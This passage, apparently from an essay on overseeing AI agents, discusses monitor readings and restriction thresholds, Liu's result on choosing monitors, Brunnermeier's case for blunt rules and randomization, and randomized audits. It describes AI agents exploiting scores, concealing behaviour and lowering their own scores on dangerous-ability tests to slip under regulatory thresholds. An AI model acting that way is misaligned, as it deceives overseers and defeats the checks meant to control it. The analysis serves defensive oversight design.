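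The overseer can fix the rule by checking for too few reds as well as too many. If it collects 100 readings and restricts the agent unless between 40 and 55 are red, it restricts about 15% of honest agents, 82% of those that exploit the score and more than 99% of those that conceal. With *δ* at 0.99, the agent's loss from being restricted has to be about four times its gain from exploiting the score. With only two readings, the overseer could restrict whenever both were the same colour, but the loss would have to be about 51 times the gain. Waiting for 100 readings delays the penalty, but the added accuracy matters far more here. Restricting 15% of honest agents is still a serious drawback.

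Liu's main result is relevant to choosing a monitor. A second monitor might give red readings 50% of the time for honest work, 80% for exploiting the score and 20% for concealment. By the usual statistical measures, it separates every pair of behaviours better than the monitor above. But if exploitation and concealment are equally common, a deviating agent also produces red readings half the time on average, so a single reading doesn't help an overseer that only needs to decide whether to audit.

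In Liu's example, the three behaviours are equally likely. Letting an honest agent continue is worth 2, and auditing one that is not honest is worth 1. The overseer averages 0.67 with the monitor that looks better, the same as with no monitor, and 0.71 with the other. Liu proves that for any number of readings, there is some decision for which the monitor that looks better does worse. An overseer should therefore compare signals by how much they help with the decision it has to make, since a general measure of informativeness can rank them wrongly.

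### Blunt rules and real randomness

In these examples, the overseer knows how each kind of behaviour affects the readings. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, asks what a central bank should do if it can't predict AI agents but they can predict it, which he calls asymmetric understanding. The agents can learn from the bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, but the bank can't express the agents' decision rules in human concepts. He compares the bank to the experts who watched the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 and took one of its strongest moves for a mistake.

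Brunnermeier argues that a finely tuned rule is a poor choice here because it requires an understanding the bank lacks, and every extra detail gives AI agents something else to exploit. Leaving decisions to officials helps when something unforeseen happens, but the agents may find a pattern in those decisions that people can't see. Deliberate vagueness fails for the same reason, and it does so sooner than the concealed rules that companies try to work out. His remaining options are strict, simple rules and "genuine randomization within announced bounds".

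He describes his policy conclusions as speculative and draws them for an adverse scenario rather than the one he most expects. He also accepts that blunt rules burden safe and dangerous activity alike, and says that adopting them would be "a retreat". To support them, he cites a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll, in which the best contract for a poorly informed principal pays the agent a fixed share of output. Like the linear contracts discussed earlier, this one is simple but has no threshold, so the result supports simple rules in general more than blunt ones in particular.

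One objection to blunt rules is that they are the easiest to learn. A model trained on public documents could easily reproduce the EU's compute threshold. Brunnermeier himself warns that a rule for halting trading would be "just another specification to game", and that a predictable central bank helps its opponents.

Whether it matters that a rule is known depends on what someone can do with the knowledge. An agent without permission to make payments can't pay anyone, even if it knows about the limit. But if a regulator releases any model that scores below 80 on a test of dangerous ability, a model that can lower its own score can defeat the rule. Blunt limits on what a system can do therefore lose much less of their effect when they are known than blunt thresholds on test scores do.

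Randomness can partly protect a threshold. Suppose the regulator draws the threshold at random between 70 and 90 after the test. A score of 79, which caused no response under the fixed threshold, now causes one 45% of the time. But a sound model that scores 75 also faces a response 25% of the time, and a model that loses nothing by lowering its score will score below 70.

Randomly checking completed work is harder to defeat, because the system would have to behave well in every case that someone might later check. The overseer can publish the share of work it will check and draw the cases in a public lottery. Outsiders could then confirm that the overseer followed the rule, and no AI system could learn in advance which cases the overseer would check.
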